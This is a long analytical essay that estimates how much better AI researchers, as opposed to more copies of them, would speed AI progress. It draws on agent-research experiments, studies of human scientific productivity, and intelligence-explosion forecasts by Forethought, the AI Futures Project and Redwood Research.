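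We cannot tell from Anthropic's figures how many copies of Opus 4 would equal one Mythos Preview on this task, because they don't include the best of many Opus 4 runs. If copies could take turns, each making the code another three times faster, four would be enough, since 3⁴ is 81. But the easy improvements come first, so the fourth copy might find nothing. If the copies worked separately, most of them might find the same threefold improvement, and even a thousand copies could still fall far short. Anthropic produced the figures itself, and it warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was and is not a real-world training speedup.

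Anthropic's evidence on research judgement is more mixed. It collected 129 moments from real work in which a researcher had taken a detour, leaving room for a better choice. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, compared the suggestions with what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5 had the better suggestion in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview in 64%. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

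### Two rejected papers

All of these tasks have a score or a known outcome. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested work that has neither. It gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was how to control a language model's persona, and the other was how to detect when a model's data no longer resemble what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results.

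The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors found the agents' opening ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too early and then defended weak negative results. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5.

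A shortage of labour does not explain these failures. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and they rarely started fresh assistants with no memory of the failed attempts, though they could have. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time or resources would have changed much, but tentatively think that more reasoning at each step would help, because earlier trial runs without it produced clearly worse papers. This is some evidence that better thinking was worth more than additional work, although nobody tried having a hundred agents write a hundred papers.

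Picking the best of a hundred papers would require a reliable judge. The agents' own AI reviewers rejected every draft and noticed many of the faults that the human experts later raised. But both papers were bad, so the experiment cannot show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them, and some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A repeat of one experiment using GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, although this agent spent its whole budget in a little over two days. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and they plan further experiments with newer models.

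Researchers also disagree about how much open-ended questions matter for AI progress. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. For example, *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that combined known methods to raise a small language model's score on a set of tests from 15.9 to 67.3 in 104 hours, slightly above the score of the developer's own finished version. If most AI research is like this, scored tasks are a fair guide to it, and running more copies will be very useful. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended.

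### From an exchange rate to the pace of progress

An exchange rate between quality and copies would be very useful in combination with the estimates of r. Suppose that raising training efficiency tenfold makes each AI researcher worth 10^κ copies of the old one. In Hex, where the rate was 15, κ would be 1.18. In the earlier notation, κ equals γε/λ, so the condition for progress to accelerate through quality alone, γε > β, becomes

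κ · r > 1

The separate values of λ and β drop out, so r and a measured exchange rate are enough. The table shows how many copies a tenfold gain in training efficiency would have to be worth for different estimates of r.

| Returns to headcount (r) | Copies needed for acceleration |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (highest central estimate for AI fields) | 3 |
| 1.2 (lowest central estimate for AI fields) | 7 |
| 0.83 (Stockfish) | 16 |
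| 0.6 (highest, with experiment compute fixed) | 46 |
| 0.4 (lowest, with experiment compute fixed) | 316 |

The last two rows assume that a better researcher does more work but does not get more out of each experiment. The Hex rate of 15 would be enough in the first two rows, slightly too low in the third, and far too low in the others. But that rate comes from a board game, and no experiment has measured the equivalent for AI research.

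The calculation also requires κ to stay constant as AI improves. But κ varies in a model that takes the best of N normally distributed attempts, where the same gain in quality is equivalent to 4 copies in one case and 26 in another. If the weaker model cannot solve a problem at all, there is no finite rate.

Comparing successive commercial models would not isolate the return to quality. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4 differ in the amount and methods of training, and may also differ in speed, price and how well they use tools. Crediting the whole difference in performance to better thinking would overstate the return to quality. Jones avoided much of this problem by using one training method throughout and measuring compute directly. Galanti and colleagues came close by staying within one model family, but they varied model size rather than training efficiency.

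A better score on one task also does not necessarily speed up a laboratory by the same factor. If the 52-fold speedup had carried over to the largest training runs, it would have equalled more than three and a half years of progress at a rate of tripling every year, but Anthropic does not claim that it carried over. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and human review of that code has become a new bottleneck.

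Review costs affect the exchange rate. In most of the experiments with repeated attempts, a computer scores each result almost for free. If experts need days to judge a research paper, as they did in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, a laboratory that replaces one good researcher with a hundred weaker ones also has to pay for a hundred reviews. Exchange rates from automatically scored tasks therefore probably understate how many weaker copies a better researcher is worth in open-ended work.

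## Differences in output between human researchers

Over centuries of work on open-ended research problems, some people have achieved far more than others. Chalmers compared Turing with an average person. He considered the gap in their design ability fairly small, yet Turing helped create the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

Thorstad considers Chalmers's example of Turing far too little evidence for a general law. Turing worked in the earliest years of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so his success shows at most that returns to ability were high at that time. Thorstad doubts that they would stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. He also objects that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. The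 gap in design ability may not have been small either, since one could take Turing's work as evidence that it was enormous. Finally, the thesis requires designers to create better designers, and Turing's machines may not have been able to design anything.

The example concerns γ, the response of progress to researcher quality. Like every other study of human researchers, it provides no evidence about ε, the rate at which better software produces better researchers. Even estimating γ requires a measure of people's ability that does not depend on what they later achieved, and most of the best-known data do not include one.

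### A few researchers write many of the papers

In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists and physicists. He found that about 60% of authors made a single contribution, and that the number who made n contributions was about 1/n² of the number who made one (summarised in Coile, 1977, *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*). For every 100 chemists with one paper, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

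If an inverse-square law held exactly, the average number of papers per author would have no finite value. It would keep rising as the sample grew, so a very productive chemist's output couldn't be expressed as a fixed multiple of the average. Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka’s Law*, reanalyzed Lotka's 6,891 chemists and found that a curve with fewer extremely productive authors fits much better. This curve gives an average of 3.3 papers per author. The 6.5% of authors with ten or more papers wrote about 45% of the total.

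Lotka credited each paper only to its senior author, so the head of a large laboratory could get credit for work that assistants had done. His count omits chemists who never published and gives every paper equal weight.

Output is more unequal in some kinds of work than in others. *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a review of research on many occupations by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the top 10% of people in many ordinary jobs produce only about a quarter of the output. On measures such as scientific citations, book sales and start-up profits, the top 10% account for between a third and nearly all of the total.

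In 1957, the physicist William Shockley reported that some people at research laboratories published at least fifty times as fast as others. The logarithms of the publication rates roughly followed a normal distribution, as one would expect if output is the product of many separate abilities. Shockley listed eight, including choosing a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, and making use of criticism. In this model, someone who is 50% better at all eight would produce about 26 times as much, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6.

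The size of this effect depends heavily on the number of abilities. Zener (1968) refitted Shockley's data with a "degree of sophistication" of 3, which in effect multiplies three factors together. Being 50% better at each of three abilities multiplies output by only 3.4. Zener (1970) also gave each factor an upper limit, and found that this version fitted the publication records of 1,539 clinical chemists better than a log-normal distribution. 80,000 Hours warns that researchers often cannot tell such distributions apart using the available data.

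A long chain of steps can have the same effect as a list of abilities. Suppose a project has 50 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A researcher who gets each step right 95% of the time completes 8% of such projects, and one who does so 99% of the time completes 61%. A difference of four percentage points at each step makes the second researcher almost eight times as productive.

These models show how modest differences in ability could have large effects, as Chalmers claims. But being somewhat better at everything is a large difference. If Shockley's eight abilities were independent and normally distributed, only about one person in 2.5 million would be at least one standard deviation above average in all of them. Lotka and Shockley also observed only output, from which Shockley inferred the abilities, so the skewed distribution of papers is compatible with very different explanations.

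### How much of the difference is luck?

A lottery produces very unequal outcomes even though every ticket has the same chance. 80,000 Hours therefore distinguishes the spread in what people have achieved from the spread in what we could have predicted they would achieve. Only the predictable part matters to a laboratory deciding whom to hire, or to a forecaster who wants to know what better AI researchers would do.

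Suppose that the logarithm of output is normally distributed, and that lasting differences between people account for half of its variance and luck for the rest. We should then expect someone who produced ten times the usual amount in one period to produce about three times the usual amount in the next. A forecaster who attributed the whole tenfold difference to ability would greatly overstate how much ability raises output.

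Luck cannot explain all of the differences in scientists' output. 80,000 Hours cites a study in which early-career performance predicted lifetime publications even after the researchers allowed for luck. But early success can itself lead to later success. Scientists tend to cite papers that are already well cited, and a young researcher with a famous paper finds it easier to get good students, equipment and a post at a strong university. To separate ability from these advantages, researchers need to measure ability before the career begins.

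### Tests taken before the career

*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) compared people's scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad with their later work in mathematics. In this contest, secondary-school pupils solve six difficult problems for up to 42 points. The study covered all 4,710 people whose last Olympiad was between 1981 and 2000. Among participants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. An increase of one standard deviation, or 11 points, corresponded to about a third more publications and 60% more citations.

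Some of this difference comes from career choice rather than from how well people do research, since a talented contestant who becomes a banker publishes no mathematics. An extra 11 points also raised the chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics by 11 percentage points, and only 22% of participants earned one. The effect of ability on career choice is irrelevant for AI systems, because their developer can assign them to research.

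Agarwal and Gaule also studied people who did become mathematicians. They compared 145 gold medallists and 520 other medallists with doctorates to about 89,000 mathematics graduates who had never competed. The medallists published more and were cited more than these graduates, even those from the ten best departments. The gap was much wider for the highest honours. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a graduate of a top-ten department.

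This pattern fits the earlier example of ideas that must clear a threshold, where quality matters most when the threshold is high. But the factor of fifty is a poor measure of contribution. Only about ten people in the sample won the Fields Medal, and the number of medals is fixed in advance, so there would be no more medallists if every mathematician became twice as good. Mathematicians win it by being better than their rivals, and a small lead can be enough.

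A high score might also help a career directly, which Agarwal and Gaule mention could happen by raising someone's confidence or getting them into a better university. Scores would then predict success even if talent had no effect on research. Their comparison between countries shows how much circumstances matter. Participants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. At 2.6% per point, the publication gap matches a 13-point difference in score. Weaker universities and the need to earn money may explain the gap, but Agarwal and Gaule could not identify the cause.

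Studies of inventors cover a much wider range of ability. Philippe Aghion and three co-authors (2017) compared Finnish army recruits' scores on a visual and spatial reasoning test with their later patenting. Agarwal and Gaule describe the correlation as significant but relatively weak. They also cite American research in which third-grade mathematics scores predicted who would become an inventor. In the same data, children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes.

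Ability may have a large effect on who becomes an inventor even if the two are only weakly correlated, because inventors are rare. If 1% of all people become inventors, but 4% of those in the top tenth for ability do, then people in the top tenth are six times as likely to become inventors as everyone else. Yet the correlation between being in the top tenth and being an inventor is only 0.1. But a study of who becomes an inventor does not measure how much better the more able inventors are at inventing.

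The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley started in 1971, gave a university entrance test to children of about 13 and followed the high scorers for decades. Even within the top 1%, those with higher scores went on to publish more and obtain more patents. This counts against the idea that ability stops mattering above a certain level, at least within the range the test can measure.

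Studies confined to professional researchers can easily miss such effects. If ability is normally distributed, people in the top 1% differ from one another less than a third as much as people in general do. A correlation of 0.5 between ability and output in the whole population would shrink to about 0.18 in this group. Selecting people for success weakens the correlation further, because a less able person who still got into a leading laboratory probably had unusual determination or luck. Ability will therefore seem less important among the people hired than it really is.

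### What a field loses when a star dies

The studies so far measure what each person produces, but an AI laboratory wants to know how much faster its whole field would move. A researcher who gives colleagues good ideas contributes more than their own papers show. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang tried to measure this contribution in *Superstar Extinction* (2010), using the premature deaths of 112 eminent life scientists. Because the deaths were unexpected, the later output of the scientists' collaborators gives an unusually clean estimate of what these scientists had added.

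The collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rates fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The decline depended more on whether they had worked on similar topics to the star than on whether they had worked in the same place, which suggests that losing the star's ideas mattered more than losing the star's influence. If a star had 40 collaborators and each lost 6% of their output, the total loss would equal the output of 2.4 collaborators. That is a substantial contribution on top of the star's own work, but far smaller than the fifty-to-one differences in Shockley's data.

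Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen later looked at whole fields and found that after a star's death, collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were especially likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star while the star was alive. Some of what a star achieves therefore replaces work that others would have done. It is unclear how much of this applies to AI researchers, since a developer could decide which of them work on which topic.

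The logician Alonzo Church published an answer to the mathematical problem behind Turing's 1936 paper slightly before Turing did, and the engineer Konrad Zuse built a programmable computer in Germany without drawing on Turing's work. Without Turing, the world would probably still have had computers, perhaps somewhat later. Chalmers compares Turing's work with the "nothing of importance" that an average person would have designed, which doesn't show what the field would have lacked without Turing.

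A researcher's share of a field's discoveries can greatly overstate how much the field would slow without them. Suppose a star researcher makes half of a field's discoveries, and others would have made each of them two years later. Without the star, the field would fall about two years behind and then progress at the same pace as before, not at half that pace as a count of discoveries would suggest. The delay would grow if colleagues had to give up other work to make the star's discoveries themselves, so the star's actual effect may lie between these two estimates.

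### From ten times the output to a number of researchers

A researcher who writes ten times as many papers as an ordinary colleague has a headcount equivalent of ten if the papers are no better than anyone else's and overlap with colleagues' work just as often. This is true whatever the value of the duplication exponent, λ, because ten ordinary researchers would have repeated other people's work to the same extent.

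The answer changes if "ten times the output" means ten times the contribution to progress, excluding duplicated work. If a laboratory with 100 ordinary researchers replaces one of them with such a person, it makes progress 9% faster. If λ is 0.6, achieving the same increase with ordinary researchers would require 1.09^(1/0.6), or about 1.154, times the staff. That is about 115 people, so the star is equivalent to about 16 ordinary researchers.

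If a laboratory replaced all its ordinary researchers with people who contribute ten times as much, and each still contributed that much after the change, progress would be ten times as fast. If progress scales with the number of researchers to the power of 0.6, matching that speed with ordinary researchers would take 10^(1/0.6), or about 46, times the staff.

| λ | Headcount equivalent, one of 100 replaced | Headcount equivalent per person, all replaced |
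|---|---|---|
| 1 (no duplication) | 10 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 16 | 46 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 316 |

Data on human researchers come from situations like the one in the middle column, with a few stars among many ordinary colleagues. An AI developer could instead run copies of one excellent AI researcher on all its chips, which is closer to the right-hand column. But identical copies may think of the same ideas more often than different people do. If so, the hundredth copy would contribute much less than the first, and the figures in the right-hand column would be too high.

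Converting output into headcount magnifies errors in the measured output. If luck accounts for enough of the tenfold difference that the researcher's lasting advantage is only threefold, the headcount equivalents at a λ of 0.6 fall from 16 and 46 to about 4 and 6. A forecaster who corrects the raw spread in publications only for duplication would therefore scale up a number that is already exaggerated.

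The computer vision study by Besiroglu and colleagues is the closest thing to a direct estimate for AI research itself. If the relationship they found between a team's human capital score and its progress held over a larger range, a team with ten times the score would progress only about twice as fast. A large difference in researchers' records therefore need not bring an equally large difference in the pace of progress. This does not mean that ability has a weak effect, because the scale of the score is arbitrary.

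### Beyond the human range

Thorstad objected that Turing is a single point on a curve. The larger studies add more points, but only within a short stretch of the curve. Olympiad participants scored 16 on average, and a perfect score of 42 is less than two and a half standard deviations above that.

Suppose that each standard deviation of ability raises output by about a third, as in the Olympiad data. The increase could be a third of average output each time, which gives a straight line, or a third of current output, which gives an exponential curve. At a perfect score, the straight line predicts 1.8 times the average output and the exponential curve predicts 2.0 times, a difference that would be very hard to detect because luck affects output so much. At ten standard deviations above the average, the predictions are about 4 and 17 times the average output, and at twenty they are about 8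 and 300 times. Output could also level off just above the best human scores, and the data would look much the same.

Shockley suggested one reason the steeper curve might be right. An invention often combines several ideas, and the number a person can keep in mind at once may limit how many combinations they notice. If an invention needs four ideas, someone who can hold four has 1 combination to consider, someone who can hold five has 5, and someone who can hold six has 15. An AI system that could hold 20 would have 4,845. Most of these would be worthless, however, and the system would still have to work out which to test.

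If human output is the product of several abilities that each have an upper limit, as in Zener's account, the best researchers are already close to every limit, and studies of people also cannot show what happens beyond them. An AI system that doubled the human maximum on three of these multiplied abilities would increase output eightfold, but doubling only one might hardly change output if experiments or equipment limited the pace of research.

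Data on human researchers are more useful for predicting the effect of a smaller improvement, within the human range of ability. If developers built a system as good as the best living AI researcher, they could replace a workforce of average ability with copies of it. Studies of people would still be an uncertain guide, because excellent researchers differ from average ones in experience, motivation and working habits as well as in how well they think. Agarwal and Gaule deliberately leave open how much of the talent they measure is innate and how much comes from practice. Improving a system's reasoning may change only some of the traits that make the best researchers productive.

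## How forecasters convert quality into extra researchers

Forecasters of an intelligence explosion need a figure for what better AI researchers would add, but they can't get one from labour data or studies of individual scientists. Some therefore estimate how many extra copies of an AI researcher would be worth as much as an improvement in its thinking. Others estimate, or ask people in the field to estimate, how much faster a laboratory would progress with better staff.

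### A better model counted as more copies

In Forethought's August 2025 forecast, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden measure AI software in copies. As in Forethought's earlier work, they count any improvement as a doubling of software if it speeds up AI progress as much as running twice as many copies would.

The forecast starts from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, in which training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Forethought then has to convert training efficiency into copies. It judges that doubling training efficiency is worth about two doublings of copies, or four times as many. With c for this conversion,

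r measured in copies = c × r measured in training efficiency

The vision data provide only the second factor. They would look the same whether c was 0.5 or 5, so forecasters have to judge the return to quality separately.

A laboratory that doubles its training efficiency can also run √2 times as many copies of the resulting model on the same computing power, which is half a doubling. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that the model's better thinking is worth another 1.2 doublings of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.0. The totals are 1.7 and 2.5 doublings, and Forethought settles on 2 because it puts more weight on the experiments.

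A tenfold gain in training efficiency makes each AI researcher worth about 16 of the old ones using the figure from the experiments, or 100 using the figure from human studies. The 16 is close to the exchange rate of 15 that Jones measured in Hex.

Forecasters can also express the conversion as a change in the pace of research. Forethought's model puts an exponent of 0.3 on copies, so doubling the number of copies makes progress only 1.23 times as fast. If c is 2, a tenfold gain in training efficiency makes research about four times as fast.

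### From 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought makes several further adjustments, because an intelligence explosion would take place under different conditions from past progress in computer vision.

| Adjustment | Effect | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | × 1.45 | about 4 |
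| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stays fixed | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find near the limits of software | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

Improvements made after training include fine-tuning, better prompts and programs that help a model use tools. Forethought thinks they could be a large factor, since some let a model think faster, but they might run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

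Forethought makes a deduction for hardware scale because researchers may have been finding easy improvements at each new scale, and there will be no new scales to explore once the number of chips stops growing. OpenAI measured efficiency in image recognition at a fixed level of performance and found that it doubled every 16 months, compared with Epoch AI's 9 months, so Forethought multiplies r by 9/16.

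For the last step, Forethought assumes that software is about ten tenfold improvements away from its limits and that r falls by an equal amount with each one, reaching zero at the limit. It expects three of those improvements by 2030, which would lower r from 1.7 to about 1.2.

Each of these steps, including the last, is proportional, so the final r is about 0.6 times c. The table shows what other conversions would have given. The right-hand column keeps Forethought's log-uniform range, from a third of the median to three times the median.

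| Conversion (c) | Final r | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (cheaper running only) | 0.3 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 27% |
| 1.7 (machine-learning experiments) | 1.0 | 51% |
| 2 (Forethought's choice) | 1.2 | 58% |
| 2.5 (human productivity studies) | 1.5 | 68% |

The evidence Forethought trusts more puts r almost exactly at 1, the threshold for acceleration. The conversion also affects how long any acceleration lasts. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits, and if it starts at 1.5, after a third.

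The deduction for experiment compute matters just as much. Forethought takes off only a quarter, partly because growth in computing power has not increased the number of experiments laboratories can run at the scale of their largest models. Ho and Whitfill divide r by three to account for experiment compute. Dividing by three here instead would reduce the final figure from 1.2 to about 0.5, and c would have to be nearly 4 to bring it back above 1.

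Forethought also estimates r from gains in running efficiency alone, leaving out any improvement in how well models think. It again starts from 1.4, then lowers the estimate to about 1 because quadrupling training efficiency raises running efficiency between twofold and fourfold. It then raises the estimate to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques that reduce the compute needed to run a finished model, such as removing unneeded parameters or training a small model to imitate a large one. It concludes that r is fairly likely to be above 1 even if capability gains are left out.

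This check omits the last three deductions in the table. Together they would multiply r by about 0.3, giving a range of 0.3 to 0.6. The deduction for hardware scale may not apply to a technique like removing parameters, but without it the range is still only about 0.5 to 1.05. So on Forethought's assumptions, the case for acceleration depends mostly on the gain in quality.

### Can small steps add up to a genius?

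A reader of the forecast raised an objection much like Tadepalli's. The reader suggested that a few months into an intelligence explosion, no number of human researchers might be able to match the best AI researchers, and converting quality into copies would then be meaningless.

Davidson replies that the conversion needs to hold only for small improvements. Suppose a researcher one standard deviation better than average is worth three average ones and speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5. If each further standard deviation also multiplies the pace by 1.5, a researcher about 5.7 standard deviations above average speeds it up tenfold. The model counts this researcher as over 500 copies of an average one. That many real copies would probably achieve much less, but the forecast of the pace is still right if every standard deviation multiplies it by 1.5.

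He accepts that the model combines two unrealistic assumptions: that better thinking can be converted into extra copies, and that copies add to the pace without limit. He hopes that the errors roughly cancel, but they can do so only for the part of the conversion that represents better thinking. A quarter of the conversion, the 0.5 for running more efficiently, represents real copies, and the model overestimates how much they add if returns to parallel work fall as the workforce grows.

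The remaining uncertainty is whether each standard deviation has the same effect outside the human range. The reader suggested that the effect might be larger there, because a human genius competes with many people of nearly the same ability, who have already found most of the ideas within their reach. An AI system that surpasses everyone would have a whole range of ideas to itself. Davidson thought this would tend to raise the estimate and proposed testing whether the best researcher's advantage over the tenth best is unusually large for the difference in their ability.

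Any advantage from smarter researchers might not last, because the first researcher at a new level of ability finds the easy ideas there, and later ones have to look for harder ideas.

### Asking researchers about speed and numbers

Forecasters have also asked researchers how much faster full automation would make them. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with five researchers. According to Forethought, their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. When they estimated the separate sources of the speed-up, such as having fewer bugs or running smaller experiments, the mean rose to 14. Forethought doubles both figures to get the effect on software progress, because it attributes only half of recent AI progress to software.

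These answers contain almost no information about quality, because the interviewers asked about Forethought's case of 30 times the copies at 30 times the speed, with ability unchanged. The answers show that informed guesses differ widely even when the improvement is easy to describe, and that they depend heavily on how the question is worded.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, distinguishes levels of AI ability. For each level, it estimates a progress multiplier, which is how much faster algorithms improve with the AI systems than with people alone.

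| AI system | Progress multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next level (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), or no time at all (15% chance) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
| Superintelligence in every field | 2,000 | |

A superhuman coder writes and runs experiments as well as the best human coder. A superhuman AI researcher also chooses and interprets experiments as well as the best human researcher. Each is 30 times as fast as the human it matches, and the company has 30 times as many copies of it as it has human researchers. With the coder, people still make the research decisions at human speed, so part of the increase from 5 to 25 comes from making those decisions faster rather than from better judgement.

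The next level, the superintelligent AI researcher, gives a cleaner comparison because it has the same required speed and number of copies as the superhuman one but much greater skill. On a logarithmic scale, the skill gap between them is twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the extra skill to make progress ten times as fast. In Forethought's median model, which has an exponent of 0.3, a laboratory would need about 2,200 times as many copies to get the same effect.

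Estimates for the same system can differ widely. Forethought reports that one of the methods in AI 2027 gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, about 17 times the published forecast of 25. That method combines savings such as smaller experiments, better priorities and less wasted compute, while the published forecast combines three methods and relies most heavily on surveys.

Kokotajlo and Lifland simulated the time between these levels by combining the multipliers with the human-only times in the right-hand column. Their median time from the coder to the researcher was 0.3 years. Four forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a combined median of 0.55 years.

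### Research taste as a separate input

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, replaced this forecast with the *AI Futures Model*, which represents coding and research taste separately. Automating coding lets a laboratory run experiments faster, while better taste makes each experiment more valuable.

Forethought's conversion counts a better researcher as more labour. But better research taste makes each experiment worth more, as in the earlier example where that worth doubled, so it can still help when more labour would add very little.

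AI Futures Project expects any software intelligence explosion to come mainly from improvements in taste. Once AI systems do all the research, faster coding matters less because the lab runs short of experiment compute. Progress can still accelerate if γε exceeds β, the case described earlier in which better taste alone is enough. The project calls this a "taste-only singularity".

The model doesn't convert taste into a number of researchers, but it depends on other uncertain numbers, including how quickly taste improves as AI systems get better and how much that improves each experiment. AI Futures Project says only some of the model's parameters are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

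The simulations range from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalls until the laboratory gets more computing power. With Lifland's parameters, the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence is 26% within a year and 43% within three years. After considering factors outside the model, he raised these to 30% and 60%. He raised the three-year figure mainly because hardware production and the wider economy might also be automated, which would speed up the takeoff even without a taste-only singularity.

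### A company with slower and weaker staff

Most people in AI have never worked with superhuman colleagues. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland therefore ask them to imagine making a laboratory worse. They describe three companies with the same total computing power for research.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
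| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | nobody above today's median | as in a leading company | all world-class |

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. If so, moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should speed up progress at least tenfold, since the improvements are similar to or larger than those between SlowCorp and NormalCorp. His best guess is a speedup of about 20 times. As with his slow-thinking aliens, a much smaller gain would require returns to better labour to fall sharply just above the human level.

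Greenblatt and Lifland point out that the two changes in quality are asymmetric. SlowCorp loses its best people and keeps its median researcher, while AutomatedCorp raises everyone to the level of its best. If a few excellent people account for most of the progress, losing them could slow progress far more than adding thousands like them would speed it up. A more symmetrical comparison would make each SlowCorp researcher worse, and each AutomatedCorp researcher better, by the gap between the median and the best. Greenblatt and Lifland avoided this because it requires people to imagine researchers outside the human range.

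Very little of the 20-fold guess needs to come from quality. Fifty times the speed makes progress about 7 times as fast if labour has an exponent of 0.5, as in Forethought's model. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest an exponent of 0.3 for parallel work when a staff grows from 4,000 to 200,000. Combining this with the 0.5 gives a factor of 1.8 for the extra staff. Speed and numbers together make progress about 12.7 times as fast, so quality needs to add only a factor of 1.6 to reach 20. If the exponent on labour were 0.6, speed and numbers would account for the whole speed-up. The thought experiment can therefore change someone's opinion about automation as a whole without showing how much researcher quality contributes.

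### What a million times the effective compute might buy

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, also by Greenblatt, estimates what AI developers gain from better algorithms once AI systems do all the research. For each tenfold increase in effective compute, he expects three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals (for example, from the 1,000th-best researcher to the 50th-best). Six such increases, or a million-fold increase in total, would give roughly 1,000 times the copies, 4 times the speed and an improvement in rank of nearly 100 million-fold.

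Nobody can rank above first, so beyond that point Greenblatt imagines choosing the best person from many Earths. He also offers a second scale, where each tenfold increase adds about 1.2 standard deviations of ability. The two scales roughly agree within the human range but differ greatly outside it. In research fields other than AI, the million-fold increase would produce the equivalent of the best person from about a million Earths on the rank scale, but from more than 10²¹ Earths on the standard-deviation scale if ability were normally distributed. He prefers standard deviations overall but thinks rank may work better near the top of the human range.

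His evidence for about one standard deviation comes mainly from tests. GPT-4, which had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, scored 0.5 to 1.4 standard deviations higher on four admissions tests. Each successive OpenAI reasoning model improved by about one standard deviation on programming and mathematics contests. Other comparisons give larger estimates. The Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4 standard deviations, and the relationship between human brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6.

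These estimates concern only how fast better software improves researchers (ε), not how much progress speeds up when researchers improve (γ). An AI system can improve by a standard deviation on law-school admissions tests without improving by the same amount at designing experiments. Redwood Research's article also acknowledges that returns to ability could diminish sharply not far above the human range, even if they are large within it.

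Davidson has used Greenblatt's figures to check his own conversion. A survey of researchers for AI 2027 implies that a laboratory staffed only by people as good as its best would progress about 6.25 times as fast as one staffed only by median people. Suppose the median researcher ranks 1,000th in the world and each tenfold increase in effective compute improves rank 20-fold. Going from the median to the best then takes about 2.3 tenfold increases, so each one makes progress about 2.2 times as fast. Forethought's conversion implies 4 times as fast for each tenfold increase, and Davidson concluded that he may have given too much weight to quality.

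Most of this gap disappears if the calculation includes the copies and speed that Greenblatt expects from the same improvement. In Forethought's model, three times the copies and 1.25 times the speed multiply the pace by about 1.55. Multiplying this by the 2.2 for quality gives 3.4, which corresponds to a conversion of about 1.8 and an r of about 1.1.

The result depends heavily on which staff the survey figure describes. The same survey implies that replacing a laboratory's actual, mixed staff with top researchers would speed it up only 2.5 times, which would give an r of about 0.7. The figure of 6.25 is the better choice because an improved AI model replaces all the copies at once, and none of the old copies were unusually good. But both numbers are guesses by people who have never worked in either kind of laboratory.

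### Rough guesses in a precise model

Another critic of Forethought's forecast objected that its statistics and formal model make it look much better supported than it is. The critic's main example was the distance to the limits of software, but the objection applies equally to the conversion of quality into copies. A casual reader who sees a probability of about 60% may not realise how much that figure depends on a choice between 1.7 and 2.5.

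Davidson sympathised with the worry about false precision but defended the model, which is about four lines of code. He argued that stating the assumptions as numbers lets others see what follows from them and replace the ones they reject. Forethought's paper describes its exact figures as "obviously not to be trusted", and Kokotajlo and Lifland say their forecast has to rely on intuitive judgement because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

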